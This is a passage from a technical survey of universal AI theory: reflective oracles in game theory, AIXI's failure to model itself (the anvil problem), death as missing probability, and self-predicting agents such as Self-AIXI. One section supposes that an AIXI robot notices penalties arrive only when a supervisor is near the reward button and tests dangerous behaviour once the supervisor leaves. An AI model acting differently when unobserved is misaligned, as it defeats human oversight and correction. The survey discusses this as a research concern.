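With the oracle, Ann doesn't have to simulate Bob, who might be simulating her. She treats him as part of her environment and queries the oracle about the environment's probabilities, which lets her calculate the value of each action as precisely as she likes. But if two actions have exactly the same value, no finite calculation will show it, and she might calculate forever. The same problem with ties made the exact AIXI agent hard to compute.

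One more query solves it. Let V(a) and V(b) be the values of her two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(a)-V(b)+1\bigr).$$

Ann asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and chooses a if the answer is yes and b if it is no. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so she chooses a. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are then optimal. If she has more than two actions, she compares each one with the best so far. Her best response is therefore a program that uses the oracle, and it belongs to the class.

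Under this rule, in a single round of matching pennies, Ann plays heads if Bob's probability of heads is above 1/2, and Bob plays tails if Ann's probability of heads is above 1/2. If Bob's probability of heads were above 1/2, Ann would certainly play heads, so Bob would certainly play tails, a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. Both must therefore play heads with probability 1/2. The randomness comes from the oracle's replies rather than from the agents tossing coins.

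Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players always play a Nash equilibrium in one-shot games, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it. They present this as a foundation for game theory in which players are an ordinary part of the world, whereas standard game theory has to list the players separately from the world and assume that they play an equilibrium.

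### A mixture inside its own class

Players who don't know one another's strategies also need a prior. We can list all programs that use the oracle, complete each one and give the resulting strategy π a weight $w_\pi$. The mixture of these strategies should be oracle-computable, because otherwise the best response to it might not be oracle-computable.

If the weights resemble Solomonoff's, a program can approximate them only from below. The mixture's probability for the next action is then a ratio of two rising estimates, like M's prediction for the next bit, and a program can't sample from such a ratio directly. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a program Q that refers to its own code. Let ζ be the completed version of Q. Leaving observations out of the notation, Q outputs action a after the earlier actions x with probability

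$$\frac{\sum_\pi w_\pi\,\pi(xa)}{\zeta(x)}.$$

Q gets the denominator by querying the oracle about itself, so it never has to run a copy of itself. It can calculate the denominator to any precision, and only the numerator has to be approximated from below, which is good enough for sampling. The oracle then completes Q by sharing out any missing probability. This can only raise the probability of each action, so

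$$\zeta(xa)\;\ge\;\zeta(x)\cdot\frac{\sum_\pi w_\pi\,\pi(xa)}{\zeta(x)}\;=\;\sum_\pi w_\pi\,\pi(xa).$$

So ζ dominates every strategy in the class and is also a member of the class.

The same construction gives a predictor ξ for sequences of bits that Putnam's diagonal argument no longer defeats. Suppose an adversary queries the oracle about whether ξ gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, and writes a 0 after a yes and a 1 after a no. The adversary is a program that uses the oracle, so it belongs to the class, and with probability 1 the gap between ξ's probabilities and the adversary's shrinks to zero. But whenever ξ's probability for a 1 is not exactly 1/2, the adversary's next bit is certain and the gap is more than 1/2, so this can happen only finitely often. From some point on, ξ therefore gives a 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, and the adversary's bits become more and more like fair coin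 tosses.

Kusum shows that ξ can also learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that M can fail to learn even this rule, although the normalised version of M does learn it. With ξ, other programs can get its forecasts from the oracle, so the class includes a hypothesis that uses those forecasts for the odd bits and predicts a repetition for the even ones. This hypothesis has the same loss as ξ on the odd bits and no loss on the even bits. If the rule takes 20 bits to describe, ξ's total loss on the even bits is therefore at most 20 bits plus a constant.

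Kusum also proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence. This is compatible with Oakes's theorem that no forecaster can be, because calibration depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Belot's adversary separates forecasts below 1/2 from all the others, so 0.4999 and 0.5001 fall into different groups. Kusum's groups have soft edges, meaning that a small change in a forecast changes its weight in a group only slightly. Against Belot's adversary, ξ's forecasts cluster around 1/2, and its errors just above and just below 1/2 cancel out in a soft-edged group but not across a sharp boundary.

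### Bayesian players in a known game

The class now contains a dominant mixture and the best responses to it, as the grain of truth problem requires, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Wyeth and colleagues prove that play in a computable repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium, in Kalai and Lehrer's sense, if each player plays a best response to the belief that every other player independently uses ζ.

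We can trace how this happens in matching pennies if the players care only about the current round. Both players' forecasts become accurate because ζ dominates the strategies they actually use. Suppose that, late in the game, Ann assigns a probability above 1/2 to Bob playing heads, so she certainly plays heads. Bob's forecast is nearly correct, so he expects heads and certainly plays tails, which makes Ann's forecast badly wrong. The other cases fail in the same way. After some round, both forecasts must therefore be exactly 1/2, and both players' moves approach fair coin tosses. Bayesian players never need to randomise, but these players do because the oracle breaks their ties.

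Leike and colleagues had already said that their construction directly implies Kalai and Lehrer's result, provided that all the players know the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues say that the earlier paper neither constructed the strategy class this requires nor proved the claim, and that players don't need to know the others are Bayesian. They also tighten the definition of the oracle by requiring a single switching point, as Fallenstein and colleagues had done. In the 2016 version, the oracle could randomise at any threshold in the gap left by non-halting, such as the gap between 0.5 and 0.7 in the earlier example, so a search for the switching point could end in a different place each time. Having a single switching point makes it easier to extend the oracle to programs with more than two outputs. Games in which players have different sets of actions then only need a version of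 the oracle that tracks which outputs each program is supposed to produce.

### Thompson samplers in an unknown game

If the players also have to learn the rules, a grain of truth isn't enough for Bayesian players. Leike and colleagues describe a repeated game of matching pennies in which neither player knows the payoffs or even that there is an opponent. Ann keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and Bob always plays heads, so Ann wins two thirds of the rounds and Bob wins the rest. Each has a dogmatic prior in favour of their current strategy, which makes both strategies Bayes-optimal, so the players never change them. Yet Bob could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, and Ann could win every round by always playing heads.

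Players who use Thompson sampling explore enough to escape such priors. If each player samples from all the environments that a program with the oracle can simulate, including those that contain other Thompson samplers, then in any computable game, for every ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The game doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the players' strategies. Wyeth and colleagues add the requirement that the prior weights sum to exactly 1, because otherwise a player might not draw any environment.

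This conclusion is weaker than the one for Bayesian players in a known game, where play eventually stays close to equilibrium. Thompson samplers may keep making mistakes forever, as long as the chance of a mistake at each time step shrinks to zero. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, one action always yields a reward of 1/2, but the agent can never rule out that a detour has recently begun to yield more. The agent repeatedly tries the detour, which takes two steps without reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, each attempt leaves its value at least 0.045 below the best it could still achieve. As with a single Thompson sampler, a player whose early experiments have eliminated all her future reward counts as playing perfectly.

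### How the class escapes the impossibility results

The oracle-computable strategies satisfy all of Nachbar's four conditions except purity. The mixture ζ makes them learnable, and the class contains every computable modification of its strategies as well as the best responses.

To show that purity fails, Wyeth and colleagues construct a randomised strategy such that every deterministic strategy in the class at some point makes a move to which the randomised one gives zero probability. The construction uses a list of all programs, $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ In round t, the strategy queries the oracle about whether $T_t$ would output 1 with a probability above 1/2 after the current history. It plays 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere in the list, say as $T_{40}$, and in round 40 the constructed strategy is certain to make the opposite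 move. The constructed strategy is also on the list. When it reaches its own number, it queries the oracle about itself, and the oracle must reply at random. Nachbar's proof breaks down here because a randomised best response may have no deterministic substitute in the class.

Foster and Young's theorem about randomly perturbed payoffs doesn't contradict the convergence results either, because those results cover only computable payoffs. There are only countably many computable payoffs, so a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution is computable with probability zero. When payoffs are computable, the oracle can complete programs that don't halt in a way that adjusts the mixture until two actions have exactly equal value. In the earlier example where Ann gets 1.02 for matching on heads, the mixture can give exactly the forecast that makes her indifferent.

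Both theorems are therefore correct, and which matters more depends on how one thinks of payoffs. Computable payoffs seem natural to someone who thinks of the world as a program, but someone who thinks of payoffs as physical quantities that can take any real value will see the reflective players' success as limited to exceptional payoffs. Foster and Young's players also use forecasting rules that don't depend on the payoffs, whereas a reflective oracle has to be consistent with every program, including those that describe players with particular payoffs.

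### One oracle for everyone

All the players have to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical but hard to justify.

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, and so is each driver choosing a side by a fair coin toss. Each of these equilibria results from some reflective oracle. If both drivers use an oracle that selects "both left", they pass safely. If one uses that oracle and the other uses one that selects "both right", they crash, although each responds optimally to his own oracle's prediction of the other. In a one-shot game, a shared oracle therefore coordinates the drivers as a traffic law would. Nachbar objected to this kind of coordination before learning.

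If the drivers meet repeatedly, they may be able to learn to predict each other despite having different oracles. Ann will learn to predict Bob if his behaviour belongs to her class, however he produces it. Her class includes every computable strategy, such as always keeping left. But a strategy that depends on Bob's oracle may lie outside her class, and then the convergence theorems don't apply.

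The choice of oracle can matter more than the choice of universal machine, because no counterpart of the invariance theorem bounds the difference in loss between predictors that use different oracles. If a program never halts, the oracle can complete it in any way, so every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle. A sequence that no program can produce with one oracle may therefore be computable with another. The second oracle's predictor then has a finite total loss on the sequence, while the first's total loss grows without limit. The class contains all computable measures whichever oracle we choose, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other measures belong to it for every oracle.

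A shared oracle is easier to defend when a single agent predicts both itself and its surroundings, because the agent can reasonably use one oracle for both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this idea. Wyeth and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle.

### Approximation and omniscience

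Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI with a reflective oracle an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to agents that are part of their world. Their main reason is that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate the agent and keep improving the approximation as it runs.

But Sterkenburg's objection to approximating Solomonoff's prior applies here too. To make a move, a player has to stop the search for an oracle at some stage, and the convergence theorems don't cover the resulting strategy. Stopping early can also leave the players without a shared oracle. If Ann stops the search at stage 100 and Bob at stage 1,000, Bob's search may have backtracked between those stages, so that their tables disagree even about the early queries. If they agreed on a stage in advance, they would share a table, but it might still be inconsistent for some of the programs they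 need to predict, including their own.

Even the exact oracle doesn't remove the assumption of logical omniscience. Fallenstein and colleagues assume a perfect Bayesian reasoner who can deduce what each action would lead to in any possible world, which they describe as an unrealistic first approximation. An agent with the oracle can learn in one query whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, however long the calculation would take. The oracle can't be used to decide which programs halt, so it doesn't settle every mathematical question, but an agent with it is never uncertain about the result of a calculation that does finish. Players with limited time have to predict opponents whose calculations they can't complete, and reflective oracles don't provide a method for doing that.

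## Agents that leave themselves out of their model

With a reflective oracle, two players can each include the other among the programs they consider possible, but ordinary AIXI can't include even itself. AIXI's equation also doesn't account for the agent being part of its environment. If a robot ran a close approximation of AIXI, its computer would be a physical object that a falling anvil could crush.

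### Actions that come from outside

AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs, so they don't predict those actions. The maxima in the planning formula supply the later actions. The formula therefore evaluates every plan as if the same calculation will choose the action in every future cycle, whatever happens in the meantime. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI's policy as fixed, with no event in the environment overwriting it.

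Demski and Garrabrant describe Alexei, a video-game player in AIXI's position. He doesn't know which game he is playing, so he has to keep every possible game in mind. But he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach his brain.

AIXI can still learn a great deal about its robot body, because its hypotheses can describe any computable effect of damage on its observations or on the results of its actions.

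| Damage | How a program can describe it | What the program leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The camera lens cracks | The images are distorted from now on | Nothing |
| Someone swaps two motor cables | "Left" now moves the right arm | Nothing |
| A fault makes the processor choose badly | The arm often does something AIXI didn't choose | AIXI itself now chooses badly |
| An anvil crushes the processor | The images are black and the reward is always 0 | AIXI no longer chooses anything |

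A more detailed program doesn't remove the boundary between AIXI and its environment. Suppose a program simulates the whole robot, down to its transistors, and a laser cuts the simulated processor in half. In the next cycle, the program still receives an action from AIXI. The program can ignore that action, but AIXI still plans as if it could choose actions after the processor is destroyed.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives an example in which leaving the agent out of the model matters even though nothing damages the agent. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Finding the code that opens the box requires a very long calculation, which heats up the agent's computer, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat. The outcome depends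 on how the agent arrives at its action, because an agent that already had the code in memory could open the box and stay cool, while one that had to calculate it would get nothing. A program that takes only the agent's actions as input can't distinguish these two agents.

Even AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI, is missing from its own hypothesis class. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, but it needs roughly $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle itself. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, that is about a billion steps. A program that simulates a world containing the computer running AIXItl must take at least that many steps per cycle, far more than the 1,000 allowed. As Soares points out, AIXItl therefore gives probability zero to its own existence.

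### The anvil problem

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle and tries to predict what would happen if it dropped an anvil on its own computer. It has never seen anything like this. It considers two possibilities, that its reward will be 0 or 1 forever afterwards. If it gives the second a probability above 1/2, it drops the anvil. The formula allows such a high probability, though it doesn't make it likely. AIXI can't consider the fact that would settle the question for a person, which is that nobody will be left to enjoy the reward. Yudkowsky called this the anvil problem.

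*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) makes the case in a dialogue between Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, and Rob B, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky. When Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience after the blow, Rob B answers that an AIXI that has always been in a laboratory will probably expect to keep seeing it. If it has noticed that grit on the camera lens spoils its view, it may even expect to see better once the camera is gone.

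Xia suggests that a human supervisor could train the robot by lowering its reward whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff, since AIXI is very good at generalising from examples. Rob B has several objections. AIXI would learn to avoid what its supervisors recognise as dangerous, and they may overlook an unfamiliar threat. Small penalties near the edge of a cliff are also compatible with a huge reward at the bottom, so the expected penalty would reliably deter AIXI only if it were about as large as all the reward AIXI could still receive. AIXI may also notice that the penalties come only when someone's hand is near the button that lowers its reward, which gives it a reason to test whether the cliff is still penalised once the supervisor leaves.

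Xia then proposes adding programs that can halt, so that AIXI can predict the end of its experience. Rob B replies that this prediction would always be too complicated. Suppose a program has predicted everything so far and will go on producing similar experiences. Making it stop when the anvil lands requires an extra instruction. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the new program starts out about a million times less probable than the old one, and AIXI has never had an experience that favors the new program over the old one.

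This argument is weaker than it looks. If AIXI's best hypothesis simulates the physics of the room and reads AIXI's observations off a camera cable, then the simplest continuation after the camera is crushed is a blank image, because the cable carries no signal. A program that kept showing the laboratory would need an extra instruction. A commenter similarly asked why Bensinger was so sure that the mistaken view of the world had the shorter program. The answer depends on which programs best compress the robot's history, and neither side has proved anything about that.

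### What AIXI's defenders reply

Bensinger showed a draft to three AIXI researchers and posted their comments without their names. One saw no real difference between an end to all observations and an endless black image with the worst possible reward, which AIXI can predict. The same researcher added that AIXI may not know anvils are deadly before it tries one, but that this is true of every learner, whether or not it understands its own algorithm. Another expected AIXI to observe its body and build a model good enough to reason about changes to itself.

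Bensinger argued that there must be a better design than AIXI, since people don't drop anvils on their own heads. One commenter replied that his own children would have done something like that long ago if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger agreed that a good design would not be enough without experience. He also said that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts out with no conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

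Another commenter described a case in which AIXI might arrive at one. Suppose AIXI runs on several computers that share all their data, each in a different city. Whenever someone destroys one, AIXI stops receiving observations from that city and can no longer act there. After losing a few computers, it can predict that losing the last one would leave it with no observations and no influence anywhere. That prediction requires only ordinary induction about inputs and outputs. Watching a separate AIXI die would teach it much less, because its own observations would be unaffected.

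According to a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. AIXI could learn about its hardware by watching its own actions through a camera, much as you see your hand holding the pen when you write. It couldn't learn this way about the part of the hardware that produces and stores its choices, which is the part that worries the critics.

### When something overrides AIXI's choices

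Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil problem until they found that they were using different definitions of AIXI. The equation determines what AIXI does only after histories that AIXI could have produced itself. If an electrode in its processor caused an action that AIXI would never have chosen, the equation wouldn't determine what AIXI does next.

Suppose AIXI would choose the right-hand lever, but engineers use an electrode to make the robot pull the left-hand one. On the usual definition, AIXI's record now contains the action "left", and it plans its next move from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller from a friend who has been playing badly. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game, and for the same reason AIXI learns nothing about electrodes.

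Wyeth's alternative is for AIXI to ignore the record of its actions. It uses its observations to work out what it would have chosen in each cycle, and treats those choices as its past actions. Its history now shows that it chose the right lever but the camera showed its arm pulling the left one. AIXI can try to explain this discrepancy. If the discrepancy occurs only when the electrode is on, a program in which the electrode interferes with the arm will soon predict better than one in which it doesn't.

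Wyeth proves that this version handles such interference as well as possible. Let f be a rule that changes the agent's actions, μ the environment, and $\mu_f$ an environment that makes the same changes itself. If $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the version that recalculates its past choices, then

$$V^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}.$$

On the left, something tampers with the agent's choices before they reach the environment. On the right, ordinary AIXI's choices reach the environment unchanged, but the environment sometimes responds as if AIXI had chosen differently. The two agents have the same expected reward. If f is computable, the environment on the right is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI can learn about it like any other.

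If an agent has learned how small disturbances in its processor change what its arm does, it can infer that crushing the processor would make all its future choices useless. It would then have a strong reason not to drop the anvil on it. But it still wouldn't think that the processor makes its choices, and would expect to go on choosing, without any effect, after the processor was crushed.

The argument requires engineers to first tamper with the processor in ways that do no lasting harm and let the robot watch the results. It is also less secure for a real machine, which can only approximate AIXI. After an upgrade, such a machine might recalculate its past choices, find better ones, and conclude that something had interfered with it before. Wyeth couldn't determine whether this would happen, but his analysis weakens the claim that AIXI is bound to destroy itself, which had rested on informal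 arguments. Wyeth could also find no solid proof that AIXI fails when it is part of its own world, so he and Hutter took up that wider question in 2025.

### Death as missing probability

Bensinger's dialogue treats an end to experience as something we would have to add to AIXI. In one sense it is already there, because AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure and loses some probability to programs that stop printing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. If $h$ is the history so far and $a$ the next action, that probability is

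$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha),$$

where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe next, including its reward. An agent is a rule that responds to each new observation with an action, so if no observation arrives, it never acts again.

AIXI's usual definition of value adds up rewards weighted by their probabilities. The missing probability contributes nothing to this sum, which has the same effect as giving death a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues prove this by adding a death state to the environment. The agent enters this state with exactly the missing probability, can never leave, and always receives a reward of 0 there. Each policy has the same value in the modified environment as in the original.

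Whether a reward of 0 is good or bad depends on the alternatives. Suppose the agent receives 0.4 in every cycle while it lives, on a scale from 0 to 1. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the scale runs from −1 to 0 and the agent receives −0.6. In the table, a constant reward of 0.4 has a value of 0.4.

| Option | Value with rewards from 0 to 1 | Value with rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay alive | 0.4 | −0.6 |
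| Take a 50 per cent risk of immediate death | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Die immediately | 0 | 0 |

The agent avoids death with the first scale and seeks it with the second. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. Here it doesn't lower the value of dying, because death has no explicit reward to subtract from. If we gave death an explicit reward and lowered that to −1 on the second scale, the agent would prefer to live on either scale.

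Martin and colleagues suggest that this could serve as a safety device. An agent with only negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of making itself more intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be difficult.

### Why survival makes AIXI feel safe

The agent in the table knows its true chance of dying, but AIXI has to learn it, and the only evidence it can get is its own survival, which always lowers its estimate. Suppose it starts with two hypotheses that it considers equally likely. One gives it a 10 per cent chance of dying in every cycle. The other makes the same predictions, rescaled so that the agent never dies. Each cycle that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 50 cycles those odds are about 1 to 194, and AIXI's estimate of its chance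 of dying in the next cycle has fallen from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. If the risky hypothesis is true, the real chance is still 10 per cent.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate goes to zero in this way in every computable environment, however dangerous, as long as AIXI stays alive. Only AIXI's own death could favour the risky hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from that. AIXI is reasoning correctly by the standard of its prior. If we drew many worlds from that prior and kept only those in which the agent had survived for 50 cycles, more than 99 per cent of them would be safe, but an agent in one of the others would underestimate its risk of dying.

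Surviving makes AIXI confident only about the risks it has taken. If it never jumps off a cliff, its survival is no evidence about whether jumping is safe, so it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. Similarly, an AIXI that starts out believing strongly enough that an anvil would destroy it will keep that belief, and one that doesn't may be destroyed before it can learn this.

A narrower form of Bensinger's worry therefore remains. AIXI can represent an end to its observations, but nothing guarantees that it will expect one in the right circumstances. The missing probability comes from programs that stop printing, and they may stop for reasons unrelated to the destruction of the robot's computer.

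### Missing probability as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* questions whether the missing probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match the agent's real chance of dying. They suggest that it could instead represent total ignorance about what comes next. If the probabilities of all the possible next observations add up to 0.95, the remaining 0.05 could belong to any of them. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing up the missing probability. An agent that interprets the semimeasure this way judges a policy by its value under the worst distribution in the set, as an infra-Bayesian agent does. This worst-case value is a Choquet integral.

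If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, so ignorance and death lead to the same value, which is why AIXI's usual definition of value fits both readings. The two readings give different values when the lowest reward is not 0. With rewards from −1 to 0, the ignorant agent assumes that the missing probability will bring −1 forever. In the earlier table, it still values staying alive at −0.6, but it now values the 50 per cent risk at −0.8 and the final option at −1. It therefore chooses to stay alive, as it did on the other scale.

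Pessimism doesn't always make the agent more careful. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a probability of 1/2 that no observation or reward arrives, then or ever again. The reward in cycle t counts for $2^{-t}$. If the agent always chooses action 1, its value is 1. If it always chooses action 2 and the missing probability means death, its value is

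$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=\frac23,$$

where one factor of $2^{-t}$ is the discount and the other is the chance of surviving that long. So it prefers action 1.

If the missing probability means ignorance, the agent assigns it to the worst case it can imagine, which is a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle because this environment has no lower reward. It therefore counts on at least 1 per cycle whatever it does, for a total value of 1. Always choosing action 2 adds another 1 in each cycle that the agent survives, which raises the value by 1/3 to 4/3, so the agent prefers it. If the missing probability is actually a chance of death, this choice is a fatal mistake, which the agent makes because its worst case doesn't include death.

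The ignorance reading has the technical advantage that, for a wide class of goals, a program can approximate the resulting values from below. On the death reading, this generally fails if some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't require pessimism, and think a well-justified way of normalising the probabilities might be better.

### A world model and a bridge to it

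Neither reading connects the missing probability to the robot's computer. Bensinger wants to make that connection part of every hypothesis. In AIXI, the link between a hypothesis and experience is fixed, because AIXI treats the program's output as its own observations. He proposes that each hypothesis instead combine a model of the physical world with a bridging rule that identifies which physical states correspond to the agent's observations. The agent would favour simple worlds with simple bridging rules and revise its beliefs about both. He and Yudkowsky call this naturalised induction.

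Suppose the physics of the robot's room takes 300 bits to describe, and the rule "I see a 1 when this memory cell is charged" takes another 40. Together they make a 340-bit hypothesis about what the robot will observe. When an anvil crushes the memory cell, the rule no longer applies to anything, so the hypothesis predicts no further observations without needing an extra instruction about death. A hypothesis that predicted continued experience would be longer, because it would need a second rule for what the robot observes after the blow.

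A bridging rule would also let the agent learn from what happens to others. Someone considering a hallucinogen can learn what it does to other people's brains and expect a similar effect on her own, because her brain is like theirs. AIXI can study those brains too, but it has no hypothesis in which it is the same kind of thing as they are.

Bensinger admits that his proposal is informal and that a precise version might have worse flaws than AIXI. Soares explains why a precise version is hard to find. Solomonoff could define his problem by specifying which environments are possible, how to score a predictor in each, and how much weight each environment gets. All three are difficult to specify when the agent is inside the environment.

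Most programs don't contain the agent, so it would be odd to test the agent on them, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it takes for a program to contain a given algorithm. The class should also include the real world, and physicists have been wrong before about what kind of world that is. It is also unclear how to score the agent, because an agent inside the world can change what it has to predict. A robot that tapes over its camera will predict its black image perfectly from then on, while one that builds a better camera may make more mistakes at first. Setting the weights requires a definition of simplicity for "possible realities", which Soares expects to be harder than measuring the length of a program.

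The agent must also reason about a world larger than itself, so it can't work out everything its hypotheses imply. In 2015, Soares wrote that there was no satisfactory theory of this kind of uncertainty. Logical induction, introduced the following year, partly provides one, but it doesn't identify which physical process is the agent.

Supporters of updateless decision theory hope to do without bridging rules. Their agent considers what would happen in each possible world if its algorithm produced a given output, and so takes into account every part of the world that depends on that algorithm. Critics reply that the agent still has to find those parts and needs a prior over worlds. It is also unclear how the agent should adjust when it gets a new sensor.

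Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest toward including the agent in its universe. In their 2012 model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Soares objects that the model needs someone to supply a prior that already expresses our beliefs about that universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. They study a much smaller change to AIXI, letting it predict its own actions along with its observations.

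## Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's hypotheses predict everything in its history except its own actions. The obvious fix is to put one universal prior over the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, so that the hypotheses predict actions too. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

### One prior for the whole history

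Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's mixture M to the sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, where each $e$ combines an observation and a reward. If h is the history so far, its probability that e will follow action a is

$$M(e\mid ha)=\frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}.$$

Joint AIXI then plans ahead as AIXI does, but its hypotheses also gain or lose weight according to how well they predicted its actions. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, the agent pulls the left lever with probability 0.9, and that lever gives a reward. Under the other, the agent pulls the left lever with probability 0.1, and the lever gives no reward. Pulling the left lever raises joint AIXI's credence that the lever gives a reward from 50 to 90 per cent before any reward arrives, whereas AIXI's credence would stay at 50 per cent.

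M covers only lower semicomputable hypotheses, but joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than those hypotheses. No hypothesis in the class describes the agent, so the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore imagine that an adversary picks the actions and ask whether the agent would still learn to predict its rewards.

They test this on what they call the simplest possible environment, where the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly whatever the actions are, because a very short program can copy its input. Joint AIXI may not, by the theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that M can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before it. Those three had supervised learning in mind, where the labels may follow a simple rule even if the examples don't. But if the first bit of each pair is an action and the second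 is a reward, the theorem implies that some sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI from ever becoming reliably confident that the reward will match the action.

Without normalisation, M fails to learn the rule because some of its probability is missing. Normalised M does learn the rule, so the wrong reward's share of the probability that M gives to rewards must shrink to zero. Suppose M gives the right reward probability 0.7 and the wrong one 0.001. Normalisation raises the 0.7 to about 0.999. Without it, almost 0.3 remains on there being no next reward. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI learns which reward to expect if it survives, but it repeatedly assigns substantial probability to being about to die.

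Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised agent learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, for any sequence of actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that defeat it. No program can produce such a sequence of actions, but this doesn't rule out joint AIXI choosing it, because no program can produce joint AIXI's choices in general either.

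### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues took a different route in 2023. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture ξ over environments and a separate mixture ζ over policies, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. After a history h, it chooses

$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a\,Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a),$$

where Q is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future cycle. This one has a single maximum, and the self-model replaces the rest of the planning.

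Such an agent is less short-sighted than it looks, because each of its choices improves slightly on the behaviour that ζ predicted. As ζ learns to predict the improved choices, the agent's later choices improve on those. Once ζ predicts the actions of an agent that looks one step ahead, choosing the best action given those predictions amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares this to MuZero, a game-playing program that trains a network to predict the results of its own search.

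Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI, but their proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class that ζ covers, and they gave no example of such a class. Reflective oracles provide one, because the best response to oracle-computable mixtures is itself oracle-computable and therefore one of the hypotheses in ζ.

The proof also assumes that the agent is "sensibly off-policy". Roughly, the agent must not expect to waste much more of its opportunities after an action it avoids than after the actions it takes. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. In his example, an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to get from one island to another. Suppose staying is worth 0.6, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. The agent has never been in the water, and ζ gives only a 50 per cent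 chance that it would swim after jumping in, rather than let itself sink. The agent therefore values jumping at 0.5 and stays. If it jumped, it would see that swimming was better than sinking, and swim. AIXI would jump, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that their assumption would hold for every reasonable class of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* refutes this with a construction based on dogmatic priors. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never comes to act optimally, even judged by its own beliefs about the environment. An agent that plans further and further ahead as time passes avoids this failure.

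### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI learns about itself only from its actions and about the world only from its observations and rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team at Google, removes this separation. Each hypothesis is a universe λ, a single program that produces the agent's actions as well as everything the agent observes. The agent's mixture ρ over universes contains both a self-model, ρ(a | h), and an environment model, ρ(e | ha). Whatever happens next, whether an action or an observation, changes the weight of every universe:

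$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad w(\lambda\mid hae)=w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid ha)}{\rho(e\mid ha)}.$$

An ideal agent of this kind finds the policy with the highest expected reward under its environment model. The paper calls that policy an embedded best response.

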